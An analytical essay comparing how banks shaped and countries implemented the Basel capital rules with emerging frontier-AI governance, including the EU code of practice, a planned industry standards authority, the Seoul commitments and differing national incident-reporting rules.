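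Regulators dealt with the 364-day line by requiring some capital for short lines too. For conduits, they relied on consolidation, which means counting a company that a bank controls or supports as part of the bank. New American accounting rules required this for most conduits from 2010, and bank regulators withdrew the exemption they had made permanent in 2004. Both changes came more than two years after the run on the conduits.

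When a bank invests through a fund, the Basel standards now require it to look through to what the fund owns and apply the risk weights for those assets. A bank that can't find out must use a weight of 1,250%. At the 8% minimum capital ratio, it then needs a dollar of capital for every dollar invested, since 1,250% of 8% is 100%. This gives banks a strong reason to find out what a fund owns, without requiring the supervisor to prove that the fund is dangerous.

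Consolidation in AI would mean applying duties to everything a developer trains and uses, including models it never sells. Looking through would mean adding the parent model's training compute to that of a distilled model. It would also mean presuming that a model is above the threshold if its developer can't or won't say where its training data came from, which would put the burden on the party that has the records. The weakness is that AI-written text is now all over the internet, so almost every new model has learned something from a larger one.

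A regulator would therefore have to decide how much distilled text is enough to count. New York's first version used a cost of $5 million, which would have exempted hobbyists and most small firms but also given developers a new threshold to stay just under. Keeping a distillation run to $4.9 million is easier than building a frontier model with a tenth of the usual compute, so the regulator would still need a power like the European Commission's to designate individual models.

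## How much did banks shape their own rules, and are AI developers doing the same?

Banks began working on ways around the Basel Committee's rules before the Committee had finished them. They also commented on the drafts and supplied much of the data the Committee used to set the numerical requirements. AI developers are now offering governments similar help.

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. In *From failure to failure*, Lall (2012) blames capture for the weaknesses of both Basel II and Basel III. Elsewhere, Lall uses a demanding definition from the political scientists Walter Mattli and Ngaire Woods, which requires that firms have de facto control of the regulator and use it to enrich themselves at society's expense.

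An official who asks a bank to explain a credit derivative is doing the job properly. Wann (2010), in *Global financial governance and the question of influence*, describes a kind of trade in which regulators want expertise and firms provide it in the hope of influencing the result. Outsiders find it hard to distinguish this trade from capture. Macartney, Howarth and James, in *Bank Power and Public Policy*, complain that researchers too readily treat any outcome that banks like as proof of capture.

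Good evidence of capture would show that a draft rule moved towards what the firms had asked for, that it would not have done so without their lobbying, and that the public was worse off as a result. Showing that a draft changed is usually easy, but showing that lobbying caused the change is much harder, because lobbyists often ask for things that regulators were going to do anyway.

### How large banks got in early

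The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a lobby for large international banks, was pressing for the use of banks' own risk estimates by November 1997, ten months before the Committee announced that it would revise Basel I. According to Lall, Peter Cooke, who chaired the Committee for most of the work on Basel I, co-founded the IIF, and the IIF's managing director was a close friend of William McDonough, who chaired the Committee for most of the work on Basel II. Before negotiations began, the IIF set up a group to advise on the new rules.

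Regulators were sceptical at first. Bank of England economists warned of "significant hurdles" because banks' internal ratings were not transparent, and two Federal Reserve economists found that large American banks' rating systems were less advanced than people had assumed. The Committee's first draft, in 1999, relied mainly on outside rating agencies and gave internal ratings only a few paragraphs. By mid-2000 every member had accepted the use of internal ratings, and the Committee's working group was discussing the details with the IIF. The second draft, in January 2001, set out the internal ratings approach at length.

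Most small banks only noticed then. Lall quotes an official of an American community banking association who said the approach was by that time "already set in stone". The central banks of India and China also objected without success, arguing that the proposals favoured large banks in rich countries. Regulators were under pressure to finish, and large banks had already spent heavily on new systems.

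The large banks won some of the other arguments too, but not all of them:

| Issue | What the industry wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Credit models | Let banks calculate their capital entirely with their own models | Refused |
| Borrower ratings | Let large banks use their own ratings | Granted, within a formula written by the Committee |
| Credit derivatives | Drop a proposed extra charge | Granted in September 2001 |
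| Top-rated slices of securitised loans | Lower the proposed 20% risk weight | Cut to 7% for banks using internal ratings |
| Starting date | One date for all the approaches | Refused; the advanced approach started a year later |

The cut for securitised loans did the most obvious harm, lowering the capital needed for $100 of these assets from $1.60 to 56 cents. The European Securitisation Forum, a trade group, had told the Committee that these assets were a source of safe income. A former Committee member later admitted that regulators had also relaxed the rules for traded assets too far, because the industry had convinced them that instruments such as credit derivatives were less risky. "But in good times, it's hard to go against the banks," the former member told Lall. The industry seems to have persuaded regulators more than controlled them, though the effect on capital was the same.

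### Banks supplied the numbers

The Committee could not know how much capital a new formula would require without applying it to real loans, and the banks had the records. It therefore ran quantitative impact studies, in which banks applied the draft rules to their own portfolios and reported the results. The Committee used the totals to adjust the draft. More than 350 banks from over 40 countries took part in the third study (Basel Committee 2003).

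Banks can bias such a study without lying. Suppose the Committee wants to keep average capital at 8 for every 100 of loans. Banks with patchy data make cautious assumptions and report that the draft would require 8.5, so the Committee scales the formula down by 8/8.5, or about 0.94. Once the rule is law, the banks improve their data and choose the most favourable methods allowed, which would have brought the draft figure down to 7.5. Their actual requirement is then

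$$7.5 \times \frac{8}{8.5} \approx 7.1$$

which is about 12% less than the Committee intended.

Something like this may have happened with Basel II. The Committee said the third study's results were broadly in line with its aims, and it made further concessions, including a lower weight of 35% for home mortgages, according to *QIS3 results released by Basel Committee*. The fourth study, of 26 of the largest American banking organisations, found that minimum capital would fall by an average of 15.5%. According to the FDIC, which insures American deposits, the study also found large differences in capital for what appeared to be identical risks, and all the American agencies agreed that the results were unacceptable.

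The agencies could not say how much of the fall was real. The Federal Reserve (2006) reported that the analysis was inconclusive on whether the study had overstated or understated the eventual requirements, and noted that economic conditions were good at the time. Investment Executive reported that a fifth study put the average fall for large international banks at 6.8%. Lall quotes a fall of "up to" 26.7% from the same study, which makes the concession look much larger than it was for the typical large bank.

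The fourth study also hurt the banks' case by giving sceptics in the US Congress official figures to cite. The American agencies responded by proposing floors for the new requirements, set at 95%, then 90%, then 85% of the old ones over three years. They also promised to revise the rules if the total capital of the banks using them fell by more than 10%.

After a floor limited the savings from using their own risk estimates, four of the largest American banks asked for permission to use the simpler standardised approach instead. The industry had argued for years that its own estimates were more accurate. If accuracy had been the main attraction, a limit on the savings should not have put these banks off so easily.

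### Capture, or a long negotiation?

Lall argues that large banks shaped Basel II because they knew the Committee's plans before anyone else and influenced the early decisions. Each later stage built on those decisions, making them harder to reverse. Lall expects this to happen only where legislators do not seriously examine the final agreement, and thinks they rarely examine capital rules because the subject is so technical. To support this account, Lall compares successive drafts with the lobbies' requests and draws on interviews and press reports.

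In *Transnational regulatory capture*, Kevin Young (2012) uses archives and interviews to study the same negotiations and reaches a different conclusion. Young agrees that lobbyists had unprecedented access, but finds that this access often failed to bring influence, and that when lobbyists did have influence, it sometimes made the rules stricter. Young's earlier thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), compared lobbying campaigns in five countries and at the international level. It found that whether firms disagreed with one another strongly affected a campaign's success, and that no single condition guaranteed it.

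A count of the issues supports Young. Goldbach, another political scientist, found that Basel II adopted 17 of the international banks' positions and rejected 26, a success rate of 40%. The Committee's own success rate was 62%, and American regulators' was 50%. But a count gives a minor reporting rule the same weight as the decision to use internal ratings, so the banks could have benefited greatly overall even though most of their positions were rejected.

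Daniel Tarullo, a law professor who later ran bank regulation at the Federal Reserve, gave the US Senate a third account. Large banks had asked in 1998 to use their own credit models in full, and the Committee refused because it doubted the data and could not check the models. Tarullo (2006), in *Hearing on an Update of the New Basel Capital Accord*, says that large banks as a group did not propose the internal ratings approach that the Committee designed instead. They criticised each version, often severely, and the Committee spent three years making changes in response. The banks warmed to the approach only once these changes were likely to cut their capital requirements substantially.

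Tarullo was arguing against the new rules at the time, so the account needs some outside support, part of which comes from the industry. *Bank associations hit out at Basel II failings*, a report on the final text of June 2004, reports that the derivatives lobby ISDA was still asking regulators to reconsider their refusal to allow full credit models. That ISDA had to ask is evidence that it did not control the Committee.

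Lall and Young agree about the banks' access, and nobody disputes that the large banks' requirements were set to fall. Lall's claim that early decisions settled the outcome is less certain. Lall says the credit rules changed only slightly after the 2001 draft, whereas Tarullo describes some of the later changes as major. If Tarullo is right, the banks gained as much from having the staff to contest every draft as from arriving first. Congress was also less passive than Lall's theory assumes, since its hearings helped produce the American floors.

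The Committee seems to have kept control of the method but repeatedly made concessions on how much capital it required. These concessions fall short of capture as Mattli and Woods define it, though they were still expensive for the public.

### What the leaked votes showed

None of these accounts could show how individual regulators voted, because the Committee meets in private. *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) used leaked records of the positions that American, British, French, German and Japanese regulators took on Basel II and Basel III, and compared those positions with what each country's banks had said in the public consultations.

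When a country's largest banks opposed a proposal, its regulator was 30% more likely to oppose it too. The link was stronger when the proposal would hurt those banks more than their foreign rivals. The views of smaller banks made no difference, even in countries where small banks together had more of the market. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that regulators were protecting their national banking systems.

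The effect came mainly from regulators who had once worked at large banks. This is consistent with capture, but these regulators may also share bankers' views because they learned the business at banks too. Haselmann and colleagues concede that they cannot clearly separate the possible explanations. They also found that the Committee weakened or delayed 11 of the 30 proposals they examined, and was more likely to do so when a proposal affected countries' leading banks unequally. The Committee decides by consensus, so one country with a worried national bank can delay agreement.

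### The forecasts of 2010 and the studies of 2026

After the 2007–09 crisis, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, took charge of bank reform, and the IIF complained that politics was driving it. Lall argues that large banks regained their influence once the public lost interest and the work returned to technical committees.

By then they mainly argued that higher capital requirements would harm the wider economy. In June 2010 the IIF predicted that raising the requirements by two percentage points would cut output in the euro area, the United States and Japan by 3.1% by 2015 and eliminate more than nine million jobs. In August the Committee and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, published their own estimate of a 0.38% cut over five years, about an eighth as much. They could answer the IIF only because they had their own economists.

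In 2011, Lall called Basel III another failure, partly because the leverage ratio and the extra requirement for the largest banks looked likely to remain optional, but both are now binding. Commain (2022) asks why Basel III contains several demanding tools that the industry had strongly opposed. Banks' lobbying won delays and lower requirements but did not stop the main reforms.

Impact studies are still a favourite lobbying method. *Isda's Basel III playbook* (Becker, 2026), an April profile of ISDA's chief executive, sums up the lobby's approach as "speak softly and carry a big QIS" (quantitative impact study). As American officials revise the last part of Basel III, a trade association can collect its members' calculations of what a draft would cost them and present regulators with the total. Outsiders, unlike supervisors, can't check that total against the banks' books.

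AI developers have an even greater advantage in information. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens also blocks some biology students, and only the developer knows how many. The developer also knows what the filter costs to run and how often people get past it. A government that asks developers what a safeguard would cost is therefore relying on a kind of impact study, usually without the power to check the developers' records.

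### Developers and the European code

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts wrote it over about ten months, with comments from nearly a thousand participants. The Act allows developers to take part, and they had their own workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, complained that this gave them better access than civil society groups had.

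The code calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, but it exempts a developer whose model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or one that has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. These exceptions plainly benefit developers, but they may also be sensible, since few organisations can test a frontier model. To show that they result from regulatory capture, a researcher would need to compare the drafts with the developers' private requests, as Lall did for Basel II.

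Developers also disagreed about the resulting code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Divisions like this made lobbying less successful in Young's study.

### A regulator that developers would pay for

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokers fund and which writes and enforces their rules under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Three days after the proposal, Bloomberg reported that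 the White House was considering a similar plan.

Hassabis argued that industry would have to provide most of the money, because the body would need to hire excellent technical staff and pay for large amounts of computing. Government salaries rarely compete with those at developers, and a body that could not run the tests itself would have to trust the results developers reported.

By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight, according to reporting by The Information relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The authority would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough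 support inside the Trump administration.

| | Basel Committee | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Public officials | A board on which public members outnumber the industry's | Three developers are setting it up; no board announced |
| Who oversees it | Central bank governors and heads of supervision | Securities and Exchange Commission | No government body |
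| Can it punish a firm? | No, but its members can at home | Yes, with fines and expulsion | Not yet decided |

The planned Authority would therefore copy FINRA's industry membership without the government supervision behind it. The three companies can fairly say that they asked for supervision and did not get it, which is unusual behaviour for firms trying to capture a regulator. But by Lall's reasoning, early arrivals have the most influence when there is no such supervision, because no legislature or agency would have to approve the result. Certifying auditors would matter most if companies used those auditors to meet their promises under the White House accord of September 2026, because they would then have helped to choose their own examiners.

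Rivals object that the founders would be writing rules for everyone else. In September the head of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere has an interest in saying so because it is a smaller developer, but a $5 million test would be trivial for Google and could ruin a start-up, much as small banks could not afford the systems that Basel II rewarded.

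The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding to the way bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, an arrangement that lost public trust in 2008. It also says allies are unlikely to accept an American industry body as a judge of international standards. It proposes that developers pay for shared testing equipment, but that none of their money go to the people who define what counts as safe. That seems the most useful amendment to Hassabis's plan, because it keeps most of the industry's money but removes it from the decision where a conflict of interest would do the most damage.

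### Campaign money in 2026

Developers and their investors also spent heavily on the American midterm elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

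The industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well, according to the newsletter Transformer's November analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. It also judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the results are weak evidence of whether the money worked. They also don't show whether any candidates kept quiet about AI to avoid becoming a target.

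The banking record suggests paying more attention to what happens after an election. Large banks lost influence in 2009, when the public was angry and heads of government were watching, but regained it in technical committees a year later. If the new Congress passes an AI law, officials will still have to decide which tests count, how many attempts a tester gets and what a developer may keep secret. Developers will send experts to all of those discussions, which few voters will follow.

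### Do the usual safeguards work?

Reserving seats for the public is the most common proposal, and FINRA already gives public members a majority. Public seats can prevent firms from outvoting everyone else, but they do not make public members independent. The Council on Foreign Relations notes a worry that these members may acquire conflicts of interest over time. The Basel Committee gives a stronger reason for doubt, because many of its members voted as their countries' largest banks wanted even though all of them were public officials.

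There is better evidence for giving regulators their own technical staff. The Committee rejected banks' full credit models because its members understood the problems with the data, and its own economists answered the IIF's forecast in 2010. But skill was not enough, since the Committee adopted internal ratings despite early warnings from the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve. In *Hearing on the Development of the New Basel Capital Accords*, Tarullo (2005) asked how many banks' models the American agencies' experts could examine before they were stretched too thin, and said the agencies had published no detailed figures.

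Limits on moving between regulators and firms usually apply to officials who leave for the industry. In Lall's example from Basel III, Jacques de Larosière led an official European review that called for more bank capital in February 2009. By October, after the IIF had recruited him to head one of its groups, he was warning against piling up new ratios, though he may well have believed both things. But the leaked votes point to movement from large banks into regulators, which a waiting period for departing officials would not affect.

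In AI, a ban on hiring from developers would be worse than the problem it is meant to solve, because most of the people who can test a frontier model have worked for a developer. More practical rules would keep new recruits out of decisions about their former employer for a few years and make them sell their shares in it. No study has tested whether such rules would have changed the votes in Basel.

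Young's finding about conflict between firms suggests that including people with different interests from the start would be a cheaper safeguard. American community banks had a strong case against internal ratings but made it about three years too late. A standards body for AI could pay smaller developers, hospitals and independent security researchers to comment on its first draft before its founders build their testing systems around it.

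## How unevenly do countries put an agreed standard into law?

National authorities can take years to turn a Basel standard into law, and a bank that lost an argument in Basel can make it again at home during that time. The Basel Committee finished most of the last part of Basel III in December 2017 and the rules on trading losses in January 2019. Members were supposed to apply all of it from January 2023. According to the Committee, by the end of September 2025 the new rules on loans and the output floor were in force in about 80% of member jurisdictions, and the trading rules in nearly 40%.

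Those figures show only whether a country has a rule. A country can also change the rule when writing it into law, and the Committee checks for such changes in a separate programme.

### How the Committee grades national rules

In 2012, the Basel Committee began a programme to check countries' rules against its standards. Its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) describes a review that takes about a year. The country first assesses itself. Experts from other members then compare its rules with the Basel text line by line and list the differences. They estimate how much each difference matters, using data from a sample of banks that normally holds at least 60% of the relevant banking assets. A second team checks the draft, and the full Committee approves it.

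The country sees its preliminary grades shortly before the deadline for changing its rules, so it may still be able to repair a weak one. There are four grades:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Compliant | The rules meet all the minimum provisions |
| Largely compliant | Only minor provisions are missing, with limited effect on stability or competition |
| Materially non-compliant | Key provisions are missing |
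| Non-compliant | The country has not adopted the standard, or departs from it severely |

In October 2025 the Committee renamed the third grade "partially non-compliant". The change was meant to make the grade clearer, according to a note on the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2022), but the new name also sounds milder.

The reviewers don't examine how supervisors apply the rules. Differences in the written rules are easy to find, such as a country's law giving an asset a risk weight of 20% when the Basel text gives it 35%. Checking whether supervisors make banks admit that their loans have gone bad would require thousands of loan files and the notes of private meetings, which few governments would show to officials from rival financial centres. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank do assess supervision, in a separate and broader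 exercise.

### The grades of 2014

In December 2014 the Basel Committee published its grades for the two largest banking markets on the same day, in *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* and *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States*. The EU assessment covered the nine EU countries that were then Committee members, including the United Kingdom.

| | European Union | United States |
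|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |
| Parts graded compliant | 8 of 14 | 7 of 13 |
| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | Internal ratings for loans | Securitisation; standardised approach for trading losses |
| Non-compliant | Counterparty risk on derivatives | None |

European legislators made lending to governments and companies cheaper by letting banks apply a zero risk weight to more public debt than Basel allowed, and lower weights than Basel's to loans to small and medium-sized firms. They also exempted some derivatives from a capital charge called the credit valuation adjustment. Suppose an airline owes a bank money on a currency contract. If the airline's finances weaken, the bank's claim loses value even if the airline never defaults, and Basel requires the bank to hold capital against that loss. EU law required none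 when the customer was a public body or a non-financial company, such as the airline.

The American deviations came from Congress, which barred bank regulators in 2010 from relying on credit rating agencies' ratings after the agencies had given top grades to mortgage securities that failed. The Basel rules for securitisation and trading used those ratings heavily, so the regulators had to write alternatives.

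The Basel standards cover only internationally active banks, so a country can exempt its domestic banks without hurting its compliance rating. The EU applies one set of rules to all its banks. Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* (2014) points out that the EU could have avoided a poor rating by limiting its lenient provisions to small and mid-sized banks. American regulators had exempted Silicon Valley Bank from the Basel liquidity ratio before it failed in 2023.

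The 2014 reviews give little sign that reviewers marked down rival countries. Five of the seven people who worked under the Swiss leader of the United States review came from EU institutions or member states, yet the United States got a better grade than the EU. The grades do involve bargaining, though. In a preliminary review in 2012, reviewers graded the EU's draft definition of capital materially non-compliant. By 2014 the grade had risen to largely compliant, which Bruegel attributes to European negotiators persuading the reviewers that the differences mattered less than they had first thought.

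### From plus 19% to minus 4.8%

In July 2023 the US banking agencies proposed their version of the last part of Basel III, which they estimated would raise the largest banks' capital requirements by about 19%. Much of that increase was the agencies' own choice. Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026) reports that the draft added 20 percentage points to the Basel risk weights for home mortgages and 10 to those for other consumer loans. The draft also allowed a lower weight for loans to financially sound companies only if they had publicly listed securities.

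The banks ran television advertisements against the proposal. Their allies included housing groups, which worried about the mortgage weights, and pension funds, which the listing requirement penalised because they don't issue shares. Two of the six Federal Reserve governors had voted against the proposal. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then in charge of supervision at the Fed, outlined a compromise that would have raised requirements by 9%, but the agencies never issued it. Barr gave up the post early in 2025, and Michelle Bowman, one of the two dissenters, took over.

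In March 2026 the agencies withdrew the 2023 proposal and issued a new package, with a headline cut of 4.8% in the largest banks' capital requirements. Most of that cut is unrelated to the 2017 Basel III text, so the difference of almost 24 percentage points between the two proposals is not all due to a change on Basel III. Debevoise reproduces the agencies' estimates, and the effect of each change can be calculated from them by subtraction. The dollar amounts here apply those percentages to the nine largest banks' current requirement of about $860 billion in common equity.

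| Change | Running total | Effect of this change | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last part of Basel III | +1.4% | +1.4 points | +$12 billion |
| Smaller extra buffer for the very largest banks | −2.4% | −3.8 points | −$33 billion |
| Changes to the annual stress test | −4.8% | −2.4 points | −$21 billion |

The 2023 figure of 19% covered only the Basel part, so it should be compared with 1.4%. Almost all of the increase has gone, but the Basel part would still raise requirements slightly. The cuts come from two areas where the United States had gone further than the Committee asked. Its buffer for the largest banks was stricter than the Basel version, and the Basel standards do not require a stress test like the Federal Reserve's. A reviewer checking the new American rules against the Basel text could therefore find no fault with most of the reduction.

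Results for individual banks would also differ widely from the average, because they depend heavily on what each bank does. Under the Basel part, risk-weighted assets would fall by 18% for corporate lending and rise by 31% for trading and related business.

At the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), Barr asked for the total effect on the whole banking system, including a cut to the leverage requirement that was already final. The answer was a reduction of about $117 billion, a little under 6% of the system's capital. Staff said the changes could make bank failures and crises more likely, but by an "immaterial amount", and that requirements would probably be at least as strict as before the pandemic. That is some comfort, though 2019 is an arbitrary benchmark, as a question from another governor, Stephen Miran, implied. (Miran wanted to know whether requirements could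 fall further.)

Bowman argued at the same meeting that regulators should care more about whether a rule suits American risks than whether it matches the international text. If the Committee demanded "blind adherence", Bowman would question whether the United States should take part. Staff added that the proposal was still stricter overall than the Basel standards, mainly because it ended the use of internal models for loans. This is a fair point about safety, but it would not help much with the grade, because the Committee's reviewers don't let strictness in one area offset a gap in another.

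One of the departures lets banks use their own judgement again, though to a lesser extent. Since American regulators can't use rating agencies, a bank would use its own rating system to decide whether a company is "investment grade". If it is, the risk weight is 65% instead of 100%, so a loan of 100 needs 5.2 of capital instead of 8. The bank would have to use the same ratings in its business and have them independently checked every year. Even so, the German evidence suggests that supervisors should closely examine companies rated just above the investment-grade threshold.

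The US bank capital rules were not yet final in the first week of December 2026. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that the Federal Reserve should finish them that month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*, Reuters), and the board had scheduled its vote for 10 December (Gayed 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*). If the board approves them, the United States will have taken nine years to turn the agreed text into a final rule, with a transition still to come.

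### Waiting for each other

The EU and the UK were more willing to adopt the loan rules than the trading rules. A trading desk can move between London, Paris and New York more easily than a mortgage business can, so each government feared that its banks would lose business if it adopted the trading rules first.

The EU has applied most of its version since January 2025, but it postponed the trading rules, first to January 2026 and then to January 2027. The second delay was meant to align with "other major global jurisdictions" and preserve a level playing field, according to JD Supra's *Prudential regulation in 2026*. EU law allowed the European Commission to postpone the rules by two years at most, so it cannot use that power to delay them again.

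The UK planned to start its whole package in January 2025. It moved the date several times, and in January 2025 the Bank of England chose January 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans. The Bank issued its final rules in January 2026, as Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* (2026) notes, but the part that lets banks use internal models for trading losses won't start until January 2028.

| | Loans and output floor | Trading losses | Reason given for delay |
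|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed date | January 2023 | January 2023 | Moved from 2022 because of the pandemic |
| EU | January 2025 | January 2027 | Other major jurisdictions had not started |
| UK | January 2027 | January 2027; internal models January 2028 | Uncertainty about the American rules |
| United States | Vote due 10 December 2026 | Same vote | New proposal after opposition at home |

Each delay was reasonable on its own, but together they made Europe's timing depend on American domestic politics, because neither the UK nor the EU wanted to apply the standard before the United States did. In March 2026, Federal Reserve staff said in turn that they wanted to understand other countries' adjustments, so that the different versions of the standard might become more consistent.

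Adopting a standard on the same date will not make countries' requirements equal. The American proposal would raise the largest banks' risk-weighted assets for trading from $453 billion to $546 billion, or by about a fifth. But the stress test already requires capital for trading losses, and the Federal Reserve is reducing that part. By staff's count, the two changes together would reduce the capital required for this risk by about 6%. A European official who compared only the European and American trading rules would conclude that American banks faced a large increase.

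Full adoption might not cost most banks very much. The BIS estimates that the final standards would, on average, raise the minimum capital requirements of large international banks by 1.0% in Europe and lower them by 1.7% in the Americas. But banks with big trading desks would face far higher costs than the average, and they also have the most lobbyists, which helps explain the years of resistance.

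### Adoption in form only

Governments in East Asia adopted many international standards after the financial crisis of 1997, under pressure from the IMF, foreign investors and reformers at home. Andrew Walter's *Governing Finance* (2008) studied what followed in Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand. Walter found much "mock compliance", in which a country has the right rules but officials and firms do not follow them. Mock compliance was most likely where real compliance would hurt powerful companies and where outsiders could not easily tell the two apart.

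Under the same law, a bank's reported capital ratio can depend on how its supervisor treats bad loans. Imagine a bank with equity of 9 and loans of 100, all with a risk weight of 100%, so it reports a ratio of 9%. Borrowers have stopped paying on loans worth 12, and the bank will probably recover half of that. If the supervisor makes the bank record the loss of 6, equity falls to 3 and the ratio to 3.2%. If the supervisor lets the bank reschedule the payments and call the loans sound, the ratio stays at 9%.

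Officials had an understandable reason to be lenient. Strict accounting in 1999 would have closed many banks at once and cut off credit to companies that might have recovered. But their leniency meant that foreign lenders who relied on the ratio learned little from it.

Japan did something similar, although it had helped to write the standard. In a 2006 article on "cosmetic compliance", Hyoung-kyu Chey examined how Japan applied Basel I between 1998 and 2003. Japanese banks met the minimum with generous accounting, including large deferred tax assets. These are the taxes a bank expects to save by setting past losses against future profits, and they are worth nothing if the profits never come. In May 2003 Resona Bank's auditors became less optimistic and refused to count as much of these assets as the bank wanted. The rules had not changed, but Resona's capital ratio came out at about 2%,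 half the minimum for banks that operated only in Japan, and the government had to put in almost ¥2 trillion.

### Why poorer countries copy the rules

Poorer countries don't have to adopt the Basel standards, and many have little use for the complicated parts. A bank in a country with few rated companies and ten years of patchy default records gains little from an internal model, and the supervisor may have no one who can check it.

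Many developing countries adopt the Basel standards regardless. *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020), a volume edited by Emily Jones, examined why in 11 jurisdictions in Africa, Asia and Latin America. It found that reputation mattered more than fear of bank failures. Politicians who wanted foreign investment used the standards to signal that their country was a serious financial centre. As under Basel I, banks that wanted to expand abroad had to satisfy foreign regulators. Officials who met their peers at international meetings did not want to seem backward, and the IMF and World Bank often encouraged adoption.

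Angola adopted demanding rules partly to keep its banks' links with foreign banks, but enforced them weakly against banks with political connections. Ethiopia, by contrast, kept foreign banks out and used its own to finance state projects. It had no need to reassure anyone abroad, so it stayed with the simplest standard. The comparison supports Jones's argument, though eleven cases chosen for close study can't show how common each motive is.

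It's easy to overlook the work that supervisors leave undone when they implement Basel III. If a supervisor has 20 trained examiners and assigns eight to a Basel III project, only 12 are left to look for bad loans, the usual cause of bank failures in these countries.

AI rules could spread in the same way. Vietnam, another of Jones's cases, passed an AI law in December 2025 that sorts systems by risk, much as the EU's does. A government can copy the categories in a few months, but it would need years to build an institute able to test a frontier model. Until then, it would have to accept test results from the developer or another government.

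### What became of the Seoul commitments

Frontier AI has no agreed international standard against which to grade national laws. The closest thing is a set of voluntary commitments that 16 companies made at a summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments in Seoul in May 2024. Four more companies joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that point.

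Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025. None of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, was among them. Some of the companies without a framework had a reason. 01.AI, for example, had stopped training very large models. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance.

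In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI graded all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored low, from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so the companies could have done considerably better by adopting each other's practices.

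These grades are harsher than the Basel Committee's partly because the Committee checks governments against a text they agreed to, while the companies never agreed to SaferAI's 65 criteria. A score of 20% therefore does not prove that a company broke a promise. However, companies generally failed to say what level of ability would make them pause development, although they had promised in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain.

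SaferAI's method shares the Committee's main limitation because it grades documents, not practice. A company may test its models carefully despite having a vague framework, or ignore an excellent framework when under pressure. Outsiders are even less likely to find out than they were with East Asian banks, where insolvency eventually revealed how the banks had really been run.

### One model, six sets of rules

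The binding rules come from national and state laws, which legislators wrote separately. A developer that sells the same model everywhere faces these:

| Jurisdiction | What brings a developer under the rules | Before release | After a serious incident | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Supplying a very large model in the EU | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks | Report within 2 to 15 days, under the code of practice | August 2025 |
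| California | Training a very large model | Publish a report on the model | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | January 2026 |
| New York | Similar to California | Similar to California | Report within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| US federal government | Agreeing to voluntary commitments | No general legal duty | No general legal duty | Internal teams and auditors promised by end of 2026 |
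| China | Offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China | Security assessment and filing, for services that could influence public opinion | General cybersecurity rules | August 2023 |
| South Korea | Supplying a very large model in Korea | Assess and reduce risks | Have a system for responding | January 2026 |

The laws differ in purpose as well as date. China's rules are the oldest and come closest to requiring permission, but the assessment is largely about content, especially political content. A technical framework that Chinese authorities published in 2025 discusses loss of control over AI, but it isn't binding. The American state laws concentrate on catastrophes and contain almost nothing about content. South Korea leaves most of the detail to a ministry.

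Small differences in wording can change what developers must report. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody has yet been hurt, a developer that follows the EU code must still report a serious breach of this kind within five days. California's definition of a critical incident covers stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. Officials in Brussels might therefore know about the theft of a Californian company's model when officials in Sacramento do not.

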